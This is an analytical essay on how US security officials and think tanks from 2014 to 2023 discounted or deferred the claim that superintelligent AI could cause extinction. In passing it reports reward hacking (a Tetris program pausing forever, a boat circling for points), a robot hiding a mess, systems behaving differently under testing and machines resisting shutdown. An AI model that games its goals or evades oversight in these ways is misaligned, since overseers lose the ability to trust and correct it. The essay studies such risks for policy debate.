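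Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only as a rule of thumb. Officials receive far more speculative warnings than they can study, so they need quick ways to discard most of them, and "it's from a film and no expert believes it" is a decent initial test. But by early 2015, the claim had a book-length defence and a published research agenda co-written by a leading AI scientist. After that, its appearance in films was no longer a good reason to reject it, and an analyst who wanted to do so had to answer the arguments for it.

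### The cost of being taken for a crank

Analysts had another reason to avoid the subject: it could make them look foolish. The testimony for this is thin but consistent. The clearest example from inside a security think tank is Scharre's recollection that people who talked about AI in Washington seemed to have watched too many films. Helen Toner told Congress in 2024 that policy conversations still often treated general AI as a science fiction dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies seriously pursued it. Neither describes an analyst who lost a job or contract for discussing the subject, so we can only guess how large the penalty was.

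Mentioning *The Terminator* did not in itself damage a speaker's credibility. Scharre used the film in the title of *The Terminator Dilemma*, a set of slides on lethal autonomous weapons, and Selva's career survived his talk of a "Terminator conundrum". The film made a dry subject lively, and the audience understood that the speaker was really talking about drones. An analyst took a greater risk by telling a room of colonels that a machine might literally outwit and kill everyone, because that claim could not be explained as a way of talking about drones. If enough analysts kept quiet for this reason, officials would rarely have heard the claim from anyone they trusted, and it would have gone on sounding like something only outsiders believed.

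Some people also stood to gain from the label. Seth Baum asked in 2018 whether doubt about superintelligence could be used as tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), a summary from his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reports that people sometimes used such scepticism politically, but far less than in the case of climate change. Some AI researchers appeared to profess it to protect their field's reputation and funding, but there were only hints that AI companies used it politically. Baum thought a deliberate campaign could be very effective, partly because it is hard to establish what a machine that does not yet exist would do.

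The summary does not accuse security analysts, and there is little sign that they were running a campaign, but they had heard the worry about funding. Robert Atkinson had voiced it at his think tank's panel in 2015, and Hagemann quoted Atkinson's warning against an AI "techno-panic" the following year. Hagemann wanted regulators to hold back and said so on his first page. That is a reason to check his arguments with some care, but it does not refute them, just as Musk's lack of a computer science degree does not refute Bostrom.

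## Narrow AI and general AI: a distinction used to set superintelligence aside

Some analysts did not rely on films and had a better reason for setting the extinction claim aside. Every existing AI system was narrow, the claim was about machines that outdo people at nearly everything, and nobody knew how to build even a general AI. All of this was true in 2018. The distinction between narrow and general AI is also useful, because it keeps officials from expecting too much of the machines they buy. The mistake was treating it as a reason for officials to stop thinking about superintelligence.

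### What the Pentagon asked JASON

The most detailed case is JASON's January 2017 study, which relayed computer scientists' low opinion of the existential warnings. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which paid for the study, wanted general AI. In its instructions, the office complained that machines such as self-driving cars and planetary probes did well in tidy settings but badly in the uncertain ones that matter to the military. To build more versatile machines, it wrote, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". It asked JASON four questions about how far researchers had got. Over three days in June and July 2016, JASON's advisers heard 17 speakers, including Stuart Russell, who spoke about the prospects for general intelligence.

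JASON's answers were mostly negative. Researchers had not made the breakthroughs a general intelligence would need to acquire knowledge, because progress still came one domain at a time. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, worked in some open settings such as city streets, but JASON saw no elements of general intelligence in that success. Nor did scientists understand social cognition well enough to design machines that people would trust. In its last question, the office cited the 2015 open letter and asked whether engineers could verify that such machines would do what people want. JASON replied that the methods were immature and that the Pentagon could help improve them.

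The advisers' definitions explain much of their confidence. They defined AI as the work of computer scientists in certain established sub-fields, such as computer vision and robotics. They defined artificial general intelligence as a small research area with few researchers and little money, whose members hope to build machines that can do any task a person might do. JASON wrote that the warnings of existential risk came from predictions about this area and did not match the directions in which AI was advancing fastest. It added that deep learning might affect general AI "only modestly" and that general AI had seen no revolution like the one in AI.

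JASON treated general AI as a community of researchers, but the warnings were about a capability. If a company trained larger and larger networks to translate and answer questions, and one of them turned out to be able to do most office work, something close to general AI would have arrived even though nobody in JASON's small research area had worked on it. The size of a research area is also a poor guide to its future. JASON described neural networks, the source of the revolution it was reporting, as "long a backwater of AI", and admitted that nobody can be certain a neglected sub-field will stay neglected.

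JASON's distinction between two senses of autonomy, following complicated rules and setting one's own goals, has a similar gap. Bostrom's pi machine pursues the goal its makers gave it by means they did not foresee, so it fits neither sense.

Engineers had already seen harmless cases of AI systems satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. CNAS's 2018 primer called this "reward hacking" and gave examples. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris before the last brick fell so that it would never lose. Another, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle through targets that kept renewing themselves because this scored more points than finishing the race. Both programs had only the goals engineers gave them, and neither had anything like general intelligence.

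JASON also knew how little engineers understood the networks they were building. It described an experiment in which a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person. The picture still looked like a panda, but the network now called it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON explained that a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, so nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input. Misclassifying an image involves no plotting, so the experiment does not show that Bostrom was right. But JASON's belief that engineers could not verify the systems of 2016 gave it a reason to be less scornful of people who worried about controlling much more capable ones.

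JASON's recommendations were better than its reasoning on this point. It advised the Pentagon to keep a staff of experts to follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, and to help turn AI into an engineering discipline whose products people can check and maintain. It recommended only a "modest" research budget for general AI, because the field was not advancing quickly, and saw more promise in using AI to augment human performance. This was sensible advice on research spending, and a staff that followed deep learning closely would have been well placed to notice if it became more general.

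Still, the JASON advisers considered general AI only as something the Pentagon might one day want. They wrote that if it advanced significantly, its importance to the department would be "so self-evident" that it hardly needed explaining. A technology that important to a military could usually also do a great deal of damage, and JASON spent about a page on that possibility.

### A finding about North American cities

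To support its view of general AI, JASON quoted *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), known as the AI100 report. It was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University hosts. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin led the panel of seventeen, most of them AI experts. The panel found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intent of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

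JASON used the panel's finding to advise the Pentagon, but the panel's assignment was much narrower than that use suggests. The committee that oversees the study had asked how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030, fourteen years ahead, and the panel looked at eight areas, including transport, health care and entertainment. The committee left out military uses, though it said it did not mean to minimise the need to monitor AI's possible effects on defence and warfare.

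The finding was reasonable within those limits. But the panel exceeded them in its overview, where it wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". This is a prediction about all future time, well outside the study's fourteen-year scope, and the panel gave no argument for it. Judged by the study's declared scope, the panel dismissed superintelligence in this sentence, though not in the rest of its treatment.

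Other researchers noticed the difference at once. In a news story about the release, gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, Max Tegmark said that some AI researchers considered the claim about superhuman robots too pessimistic. Russell agreed that AI was no imminent threat, but he rejected the conclusion that there was no long-term risk, which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns. Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, complained that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". He was right that there were no data on superintelligent machines, but this is just as much of a problem for the claim that they are probably impossible.

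The panel's leaders wanted their report to prompt conversations about how society should shape AI, as Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, but JASON used it to settle the matter. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made the claim stronger still when it summarised JASON's study for its readers in January 2017. According to the summary, a revolt of robots against their creators was far over the horizon and "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", which went further than JASON had. In about four months, a finding that AI would not threaten humanity soon had become a suggestion that it might never do so.

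### Two guides for policymakers

The body of the CNAS primer is more careful than Robert Work's preface. It makes the usual distinction between narrow systems and "hypothetical future" general ones, and notes that machines "at least for now" lack the reasoning that lets a person make coffee, take a call from work and then put a toddler's shoes on. The primer then covers what narrow systems can do and how they fail. It never discusses the fear, raised in the preface, that machines will kill us.

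The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, gave Congress a shorter version of this distinction in April 2018. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, shares its title with the CSIS study by Sheppard and Hunter. The service writes for members and their staff, who often have no time to read anything else on a subject. The report stated that all current AI systems are narrow and that experts "generally agree" that general AI is many decades away, then turned to the growing power of narrow AI. The issues it listed for Congress were practical ones such as funding, oversight, autonomous weapons and Chinese investment. The January 2019 edition kept the sentence about many decades almost word for word.

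A sentence like that sets the question aside indefinitely. A congressional aide reading it would conclude that general AI is far off and that experts agree on this, without learning how much the experts' estimates varied or what sort of progress should prompt Congress to ask again.

### The argument and its premises

JASON supplied one half of an argument that the Congressional Research Service completed. Taken together, it has four premises:

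1. Today's AI is narrow.
2. Progress in narrow AI does not lead to general AI.
3. General AI is many decades away.
4. Policy should address what exists.

If all four hold, officials seem to be entitled to leave general AI, and any superintelligence that might follow it, out of their plans.

Analysts were correct that the AI of their day was narrow, but they made a matter of degree sound like a difference in kind. CNAS's own examples differ in how general they are. In 2014 DeepMind developed a single algorithm that learned to play 49 Atari video games, more than half of them at or above roughly human level. DeepMind had to train a new player for each game, so the algorithm was general but each player was narrow. AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2017, had the same limitation. In February 2018, DeepMind trained one system to do 30 tasks in a simulated environment.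 It learned new tasks without forgetting the old ones, and practice at some of them made it better at others.

A system with 30 simulated tasks is still a very long way from a person, and "narrow" was a fair word for it. But an official who heard only that word in 2014 and again in 2018 would have concluded that nothing had changed. (GPT-3 in 2020 and Gato in 2022 would stretch the word much further.)

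The CNAS primer defines intelligence as a measure of how well a system can work out the best way to achieve its goals "in a wide range of environments". This is close to what Bostrom means by the word, and it counts breadth as part of intelligence. By this definition, a program that plays perfect Go but can do nothing else is barely intelligent. CNAS also describes AI research as devoted to making machines more intelligent, which implies that the field is trying to make them more general. CNAS did not draw this conclusion, which fits poorly with treating general AI as a separate and hypothetical subject.

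JASON argued that progress in narrow AI does not lead to general AI, and its best evidence came from games. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, an article in *The New York Times* predicted that a machine would need something like human intuition to win at Go, and that if one ever beat a human champion, AI would be starting to become "as good as the real thing". DeepMind's AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks with a massive search through possible moves. JASON saw no breakthrough in general machine cognition in AlphaGo, just as there had been none in Deep Blue. People had twice mistaken a hard specialised task for a test of general intelligence, and could be expected to do so again.

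The same history can support the opposite lesson. If more data and faster computers keep solving tasks that seem to need general intelligence, nobody can say in advance which tasks they will not solve. In JASON's example, a network could tell from a photograph that a street musician was playing an accordion, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in his tip bag. JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would be able to do that too, given a large enough set of data on human behaviour. It saw "no clear, bright line" between what networks could already do and what people still thought required general AI.

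JASON also found that successes in AI keep shifting the boundary between AI and general AI, and expected this to continue. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the boundary in policy. If people call a task "general" until a machine can do it and "narrow" afterwards, the premise that progress in narrow AI won't lead to general AI is true by definition, whatever machines learn to do, and is no longer a forecast.

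JASON had one argument that was not circular. Deep networks needed enormous sets of labelled examples, and for many human skills no such sets exist. Research over the following years could test whether that limit held. JASON already knew of partial exceptions, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system generates its own training data by trial and error.

Expert forecasts from this period give little support for certainty about whether general AI is many decades away. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, noted in 2017 that most AI experts had expected AI's victory at Go to take another 15 to 20 years. People may remember that forecast because it failed so badly, and the same documents also show experts erring the other way. JASON's summary described policy as a bigger obstacle to self-driving cars than technology, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence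 expected autonomous transport to become commonplace soon. At the end of 2022, companies offered driverless rides in only a handful of cities.

Experts expected AI to master Go later than it did and expected self-driving cars too soon, so their forecasts for general AI may be off by decades in either direction. Russell later made a similar point in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, writing that he could sketch the next decade of progress under the existing approach, but that the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI were "much harder to predict". CNAS therefore had better grounds for calling the future of AI "highly uncertain" than the Congressional Research Service had for reporting agreement that general AI was many decades away.

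None of these analysts consistently applied the principle that policy should address what exists, and security policy would be impossible if they did. The principle has some merit, because officials cannot write detailed rules for a machine whose design nobody knows. But the Third Offset was a plan for technology that the United States did not yet have. The Congressional Research Service asked Congress to consider limits on lethal autonomous weapons, although Selva had estimated that a weapon that decides for itself whom to kill was about ten years away. JASON recommended spending money on general AI while denying that it was close.

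The principle is more convincing when applied only to regulation. A government that is not ready to regulate general AI can still pay for research on controlling it and ask someone to watch for signs of its arrival. Both measures cost little, and neither requires knowing how general AI will be designed.

### Whether a catastrophe needs general AI

Even if every premise were true, officials could safely ignore the subject only if nothing short of general AI could escape human control and do immense harm. The analysts were partly right about this. Bostrom's machine defeats the people who try to stop it, so it must anticipate what they will do. A Go program cannot resist being unplugged, because it has learned nothing about computers, plugs or people. Accidents with narrow systems could still kill many people, but a system would need considerable breadth to outwit everyone.

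The extinction claim does not require AI that is general in JASON's sense, able to do any task that a person might do. CNAS's illustration of general-purpose reasoning ends with putting shoes on a toddler. A machine that could write excellent software, find weaknesses in other people's software, persuade strangers and plan months ahead, but could not put a shoe on a child, would fail the test for general AI. An official who was waiting for general AI before taking the extinction claim seriously would still be waiting after such a machine was built, although the abilities it lacked would be of no use to it in a struggle with its makers.

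The problem of badly chosen goals may also grow before machines become general. Russell argued in the same essay that the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise, would become steadily less workable as machines moved into the real world, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. A boat that circles for points harms nobody, but the same fault in a system that manages a power grid could do a lot of damage, even if the system could do nothing else.

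A list of abilities that make a system hard to control, such as finding flaws in software or behaving differently during testing, would have been more useful to officials than the distinction between narrow and general AI. Someone could have checked new systems against the list each year. CNAS came closest to this. It named progress towards more general-purpose systems and progress on safety as key variables in the future of AI, and urged the government to spend more on safety research. It did not suggest how to measure progress towards generality, or what officials should do if it came quickly.

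## Decades away, and the same policies either way

Some officials set the extinction claim aside more carefully, by deferring it rather than laughing at it or arguing that it was false. The fullest example came from the White House in October 2016. It included a few signs by which officials might recognise that general AI was getting closer, which the later CNAS primer lacked.

### What the White House concluded

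The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the federal government. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on AI, with members from agencies including the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The White House science office co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 written comments, including Hagemann's. The council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew on all of this work.

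The passage on superintelligence is less than a page long, but it is fairer than most of what security analysts wrote. The council described runaway self-improvement and acknowledged that, in the worst case, people would lose control of their destiny or become extinct. It noted that science fiction had long told this story, but it based its skepticism on the state of research and expert opinion. It wrote that a "broad chasm" separated narrow AI from general AI, that decades of attempts to broaden narrow systems had made little headway, and that private-sector experts agreed general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

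The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

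The council had also asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. They suggested three milestones:

- A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot that does all the routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- Researchers find one method that works where they previously needed several different ones.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

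The council wanted its subcommittee to watch for these milestones, update the list and report regularly to senior officials. It asked companies to tell the government if they expected to reach one soon, and warned that progress would be harder to follow if competition made their laboratories more secretive.

The council had therefore said what would end the wait, but it had not tied any decision to reaching that point. Language models went some way towards the transfer learning milestone within a few years, and officials who noticed would still have had to work out what to do.

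### Obama and Kania

Wired published an interview with Obama on 12 October, the same day as the covering letter. According to MIT News, he had agreed to guest-edit an issue of the magazine and chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted the relevant passages in a blog post, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He had talked to people such as Musk, and saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to "figure it out".

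A year later Elsa Kania, a China specialist at CNAS, published *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) on the national security site Lawfare. In one sentence, she wrote that superintelligence "merits discussion" but "remains a relatively distant possibility". She then turned to the mistakes that armed forces might make with existing AI. For example, a program that misread a satellite image or mistranslated an intercepted message could give commanders a false alarm during a crisis. Given that subject, she didn't need to settle when superintelligence would arrive. But she gave no reason for calling it distant, and in the next paragraph she observed that AI had mastered Go at least a decade earlier than expected.

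These officials and analysts relied on two arguments that are easy to confuse, though someone could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that general AI is decades away, so people can deal with it later. The second is that the government should do the same things now whether or not the fears are justified, so it does not need to find out whether they are.

### Whether there was time to wait

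The council's estimate of "at least decades" looks too confident given its own footnotes. One gives a range of expert opinion on when general AI will arrive, from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. Another cites a review of technology forecasts which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. The council had good reasons to distrust early dates, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years. But these failed predictions don't show that the council's later date is right.

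Even if the council was right about the date, whether officials could wait depends on how long it would take to learn to control general AI, which the council did not estimate. In arguing for steady research funding, it reported that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods take as long and general AI arrives in 2046, thirty years after the report, researchers need the basic ideas by 2031. If it arrives in 2036, just after the period in which the covering letter called it very unlikely, they need them by 2021. They must also train in the subject first, and hardly anyone taught it in 2016.

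The council had evidence that useful work could begin before anyone knew how a general AI would be designed, although the usual objection, that such early work would be wasted, is reasonable for some research. It quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose running example is a cleaning robot that might cover up a mess instead of removing it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics that it called "shovel ready" in a submission to the White House that MIRI excerpted. One was interruptibility, or how to build a system with no incentive to resist when people try to stop it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote in his own submission that public funding could help researchers start early on systems that share their users' values, rather than react once something had gone wrong.

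Sceptics of superintelligence also wanted safety research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence that Bostrom had raised. It said in the same submission that research on making AI safer and more robust was urgent.

Like the principle that policy should address what exists, the argument that superintelligence is decades away justifies delaying rules but not research. The council recognised this when it recommended funding long-term work, but Obama's remark about the grandchildren suggests a much longer wait.

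### A warning that everyone accepts

Obama's plan also depended on people seeing general AI coming. A few weeks after Kania's article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would be no sign that everyone agreed on. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students answered a questionnaire as smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time.

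Yudkowsky attributed this to people's fear of looking foolish in front of others. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. He expected many signs that general AI was coming, all of them open to dispute, but no equivalent of the alarm. Analysts who kept quiet about superintelligence to protect their reputations were in much the same position as the students.

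He also doubted that experts would know when a breakthrough was near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. If the people closest to a breakthrough could be so wrong, an official in Washington would be even less likely to see one coming.

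One reader who replied to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong made this point mathematically. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you will need twenty more rolls on average, and this is still true just before the 1 comes up. If a breakthrough had the same one-in-twenty chance of arriving each year, an expert's best estimate would always be "twenty years away", and nobody would get any warning from it. The comparison suits a field that depends on sudden insights better than one that advances steadily through larger networks and more data, because people can measure and extrapolate steady progress.

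Yudkowsky's examples are also selective. Wright and Fermi expected progress to be slower than it was, but Simon expected it to be faster, and one could list many examples of either mistake. This weakens the suggestion that breakthroughs usually come sooner than experts think, but not his main point that an expert's confident prediction of "decades" gives officials very little information.

His argument is weaker when he suggests that without an alarm, people will keep putting off action until it is too late. Grace (2021) disputed his account of how alarms work. People have acted on the ozone hole and the risks of recombinant DNA, for example, without any single moment when it became respectable to worry. Another LessWrong reader observed that people leave a building when they hear an alarm partly because they have practised since childhood. Officials could prepare in a similar way by choosing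 a milestone in advance and agreeing what they will do when a machine reaches it. The White House had a list of milestones and could have added agreed responses to it.

Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the Stanford panel that JASON quoted, was more confident about warnings. He argued that certain advances would serve as "canaries", like the birds miners took underground to detect gas, and would give people ample time. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that people should worry much sooner if the time between the canaries' collapse and general AI is short. The disagreement is partly about how long the remaining work would take. Even a ten-year warning would be too short if safety methods need 15 years to mature.

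### Policies that would differ

The argument from identical policies is cleverer, and its logic is sound. People need to know whether something is true only if the answer would change what they do. If the two sets of policies were nearly identical, as the council claimed, it was right not to spend time deciding whether the fears were justified.

HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* (2016) accepted the council's logic and called its report a step in the right direction, but objected that it assumed the long-term concerns really were long-term. This matters because the council claimed only that policies would be the same in the near to medium term. That claim is hard to believe if general AI might arrive in that period, since a government that expected a superintelligence within 15 years would hardly carry on as normal. So the argument that policies would be the same depends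 partly on the argument that general AI is decades away.

Even with general AI decades away, the council's own advice shows that policy depends on whether the fears are justified. The council recommended research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges. A government would have little reason to study how to control a superintelligence if it knew the fears were baseless, and would want to spend a great deal on it if it knew they were justified. A modest programme is a sensible compromise for a government that does not know, but learning more about the risk could change that policy.

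People who feared superintelligence still saw value in the compromise. MIRI called the report "very promising" and highlighted its recommendation on long-term research and its passage on milestones. MIRI also noted that the council had cited one of its papers.

Policy on the pace of development depends more clearly on whether the fears are justified. The council argued strongly for more federal money, partly because it would lead to "faster progress on AI". It quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who said his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough". This is good advice if the fears are baseless. But if they are justified, faster progress towards general AI leaves less time to learn how to control it, and the government would at least want safety research to grow faster than the rest. The council recommended increasing the roughly $1.1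 billion a year the government was spending on unclassified AI research, but did not reserve a share for safety. A companion research plan did have a section on long-term safety, as HuffPost acknowledged. Someone who accepted the fears might still oppose slowing American research, because other countries could carry on without it. But they would have to argue for that position, whereas the council treated speed as an obvious benefit.

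The risk of losing control of a system also changes the case for openness. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws, then released all the competitors' code so that others could learn from it. This is usually a good idea for ordinary software, but releasing a system that might escape control would put it in the hands of even the least careful people who wanted it.

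The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the council's low estimate of AI had weakened its advice on this subject. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the council's remark that many people had compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He admitted that this could help bad people build dangerous ones, so he also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The council had only asked companies to keep the government informed. People who took the fears seriously could disagree with Hibbard about publication, but they had much more reason than others to want government monitoring.

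Testing is another example, although the council did not present it as one. It cited Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought that because people cannot see how AI systems reach their results, the best way to prevent unintended outcomes is to list the bad ones and test for each. That is sound for a program that labels photographs, but more tests of the same kind would not expose the treacherous turn that Bostrom described. Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote in his submission that researchers should not build superintelligent machines by trial and error, and needed a theory that would let them predict a machine's behaviour before they ran it, even in a test.

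Finally, the council wanted more international engagement on AI and noted that the United States had held bilateral discussions with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy. Neither China nor Russia was on the list, though both belonged to some of the wider bodies the council mentioned, such as the United Nations. Working with friendly countries and monitoring the rest makes sense if AI is mainly a source of growth and better weapons, but if a careless laboratory anywhere could endanger everyone, the governments most worth talking to are those whose laboratories might build superintelligence first, including unfriendly ones.

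Kania's article is the best evidence for the council on this point, because she recommended cooperation with rivals without appealing to the risk of superintelligence. She thought the United States, China and Russia all wanted to avoid escalating a conflict by accident. She proposed that their armed forces test military AI thoroughly, keep independent ways of checking its results, build in "circuit breakers" to halt unintended clashes, and make its decisions explainable. Someone who feared superintelligence would want all of these too. But an agreement between armed forces would not cover private companies, which could just as easily build the machine Bostrom feared.

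## The claim that superintelligence distracts from nearer dangers

Kania moved from superintelligence to misread satellite images within a few lines and did not explain why the images deserved more space. Other writers did give a reason. They argued that talk of superintelligence does harm now, because it draws attention away from dangers that already exist. Their argument has three premises:

1. Officials, analysts and donors have limited attention, money and credibility.
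2. Talk of extinction uses some of these up, at the expense of work on autonomous weapons, hacking, surveillance and unreliable military systems.
3. Those nearer dangers deserve them more.

Someone could accept all three and still think the extinction claim might be true. Whether the nearer dangers deserve more attention depends partly on how likely extinction is. If the chance were one in five, hardly anyone would call the subject a distraction. So an analyst has to judge the extinction claim before she can use this argument against discussing it.

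### Overpopulation on Mars

AI researchers made this argument more often than security analysts did. Its most quoted line comes from Andrew Ng, who taught at Stanford and was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a 2015 interview in Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted one day, he said, but it was "just not productive" to work on that yet. He added that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

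Ng's main point is that early work would achieve nothing, which is a different complaint from distraction. His comparison with overcrowding is also weak, because overcrowding builds up slowly and everyone can see it coming, whereas Bostrom thought that machine intelligence might take off too fast for anyone to respond. Ng was milder than some of the people who quoted him. According to Fortune (2016), he did not object to committees studying the matter, but he did not want to sit on one. He came closer to the distraction argument in a talk reported by Stanford GSB (2017), where he said hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs.

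In a 2016 opinion article for The New York Times, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers thought his views were implausible or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas.

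Ng's comparison, first made about a remote danger, soon became a reason to worry less about a near one. Ng applied it to "evil superintelligence" in a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, but to "killer robots" at public events. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) then cited Ng as a less concerned observer, quoting the killer-robot version next to a letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The weapons in the letter were not a remote danger, since South Korea already had a sentry robot that could shoot people.

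### A nuclear historian's version

Among security authors, Edward Moore Geist made this claim most clearly. Geist, a historian and nuclear security fellow at Stanford who had previously been a fellow at RAND, reviewed Bostrom's book for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). He called superintelligence "mostly a distraction" from the problems that AI was already causing. He worried that DARPA's submarine-hunting drones could soon upset old strategic assumptions, since nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to strike back after a surprise attack. He wrote that AI could threaten human survival without being smarter than people if it made familiar weapons faster, cheaper and more deadly.

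Geist also explained why he thought Bostrom was wrong. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell hoped that a few powerful methods of reasoning would make machines intelligent. Their General Problem Solver could solve any fully specified puzzle, but it was bad at practical problems, which are seldom fully specified. Researchers concluded that a program's power comes mostly from what it knows. Geist therefore doubted that a machine could become superintelligent by improving its reasoning. He also doubted that adding knowledge would be enough, because the more a machine knows, the longer it takes to use that knowledge. Other people can check these claims, as they can check Bengio's doubts about recalcitrance.

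But one of Geist's examples suggests that AI safety research was worth funding. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could rewrite its own concepts and rules. In 1981 it won a national war-game tournament with a fleet so strange that experienced players laughed at it, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had to weed out its bad ideas and stop it from damaging its own control structure, and he eventually limited its power to modify itself. Geist inferred that a self-improving machine could not keep its goals fixed, and that they would probably mutate into something like the drives to survive and reproduce, even in machines no smarter than people.

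This is a good objection to Bostrom's hope that a machine with friendly values would protect people. But it does not reassure anyone worried about loss of control, since Geist thought these less intelligent machines were far more plausible than Bostrom's. He still concluded that money for the safety research Bostrom proposed would do more good if spent on existing risks. A year later, Geist (2016) wrote in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select their own targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

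Other security authors ranked superintelligence below nearer dangers without arguing for it. Around 2020, in *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues introduced a set of essays on AI and international security. They wrote that some of AI's biggest effects would come "not from superintelligence or 'killer robots,'" but from trusting algorithms with choices that people used to make. They had good evidence that this trust is dangerous. Researchers had, for example, altered a model of a turtle so that software reliably took it for a rifle. But they gave no reason for ranking superintelligence lower.

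They also listed killer robots among the overrated dangers, whereas Baum's summary of the near-term worries of people like Crawford included excessive violence by military robots. RAND Europe (2025) later complained that debate about military AI too often favours autonomous weapons or general AI "at the expense of other topics". One contributor to the *Policy Roundtable* essays worried that talk of an AI arms race might crowd out discussion of allies and global inequality. Anyone who studies a neglected subject can make this complaint about a popular one, so it needs evidence that the popular subject has displaced something.

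### Attention, money and credibility

There is only weak evidence that superintelligence took attention from other subjects in Washington between 2014 and 2022. JASON wrote about a page on the existential warnings, the White House wrote less than a page on superintelligence in 2016, and Daniels and Chang wrote nothing about it. These are only a few documents, but so little text seems unlikely to have displaced other subjects. Over the same years, diplomats met repeatedly to discuss autonomous weapons.

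The argument became more plausible after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when presidents and prime ministers began to talk about superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made it in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He accepted that officials could in theory address both kinds of risk, but wrote that limited attention, resources and political capital often force them to choose. His best example was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available and so did little about products already on sale.

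That looks like displacement, although the cause is uncertain. Companies that wanted light regulation had a reason to steer officials towards future models whether or not anyone feared extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly questions the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by causing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which made people more worried about extinction.

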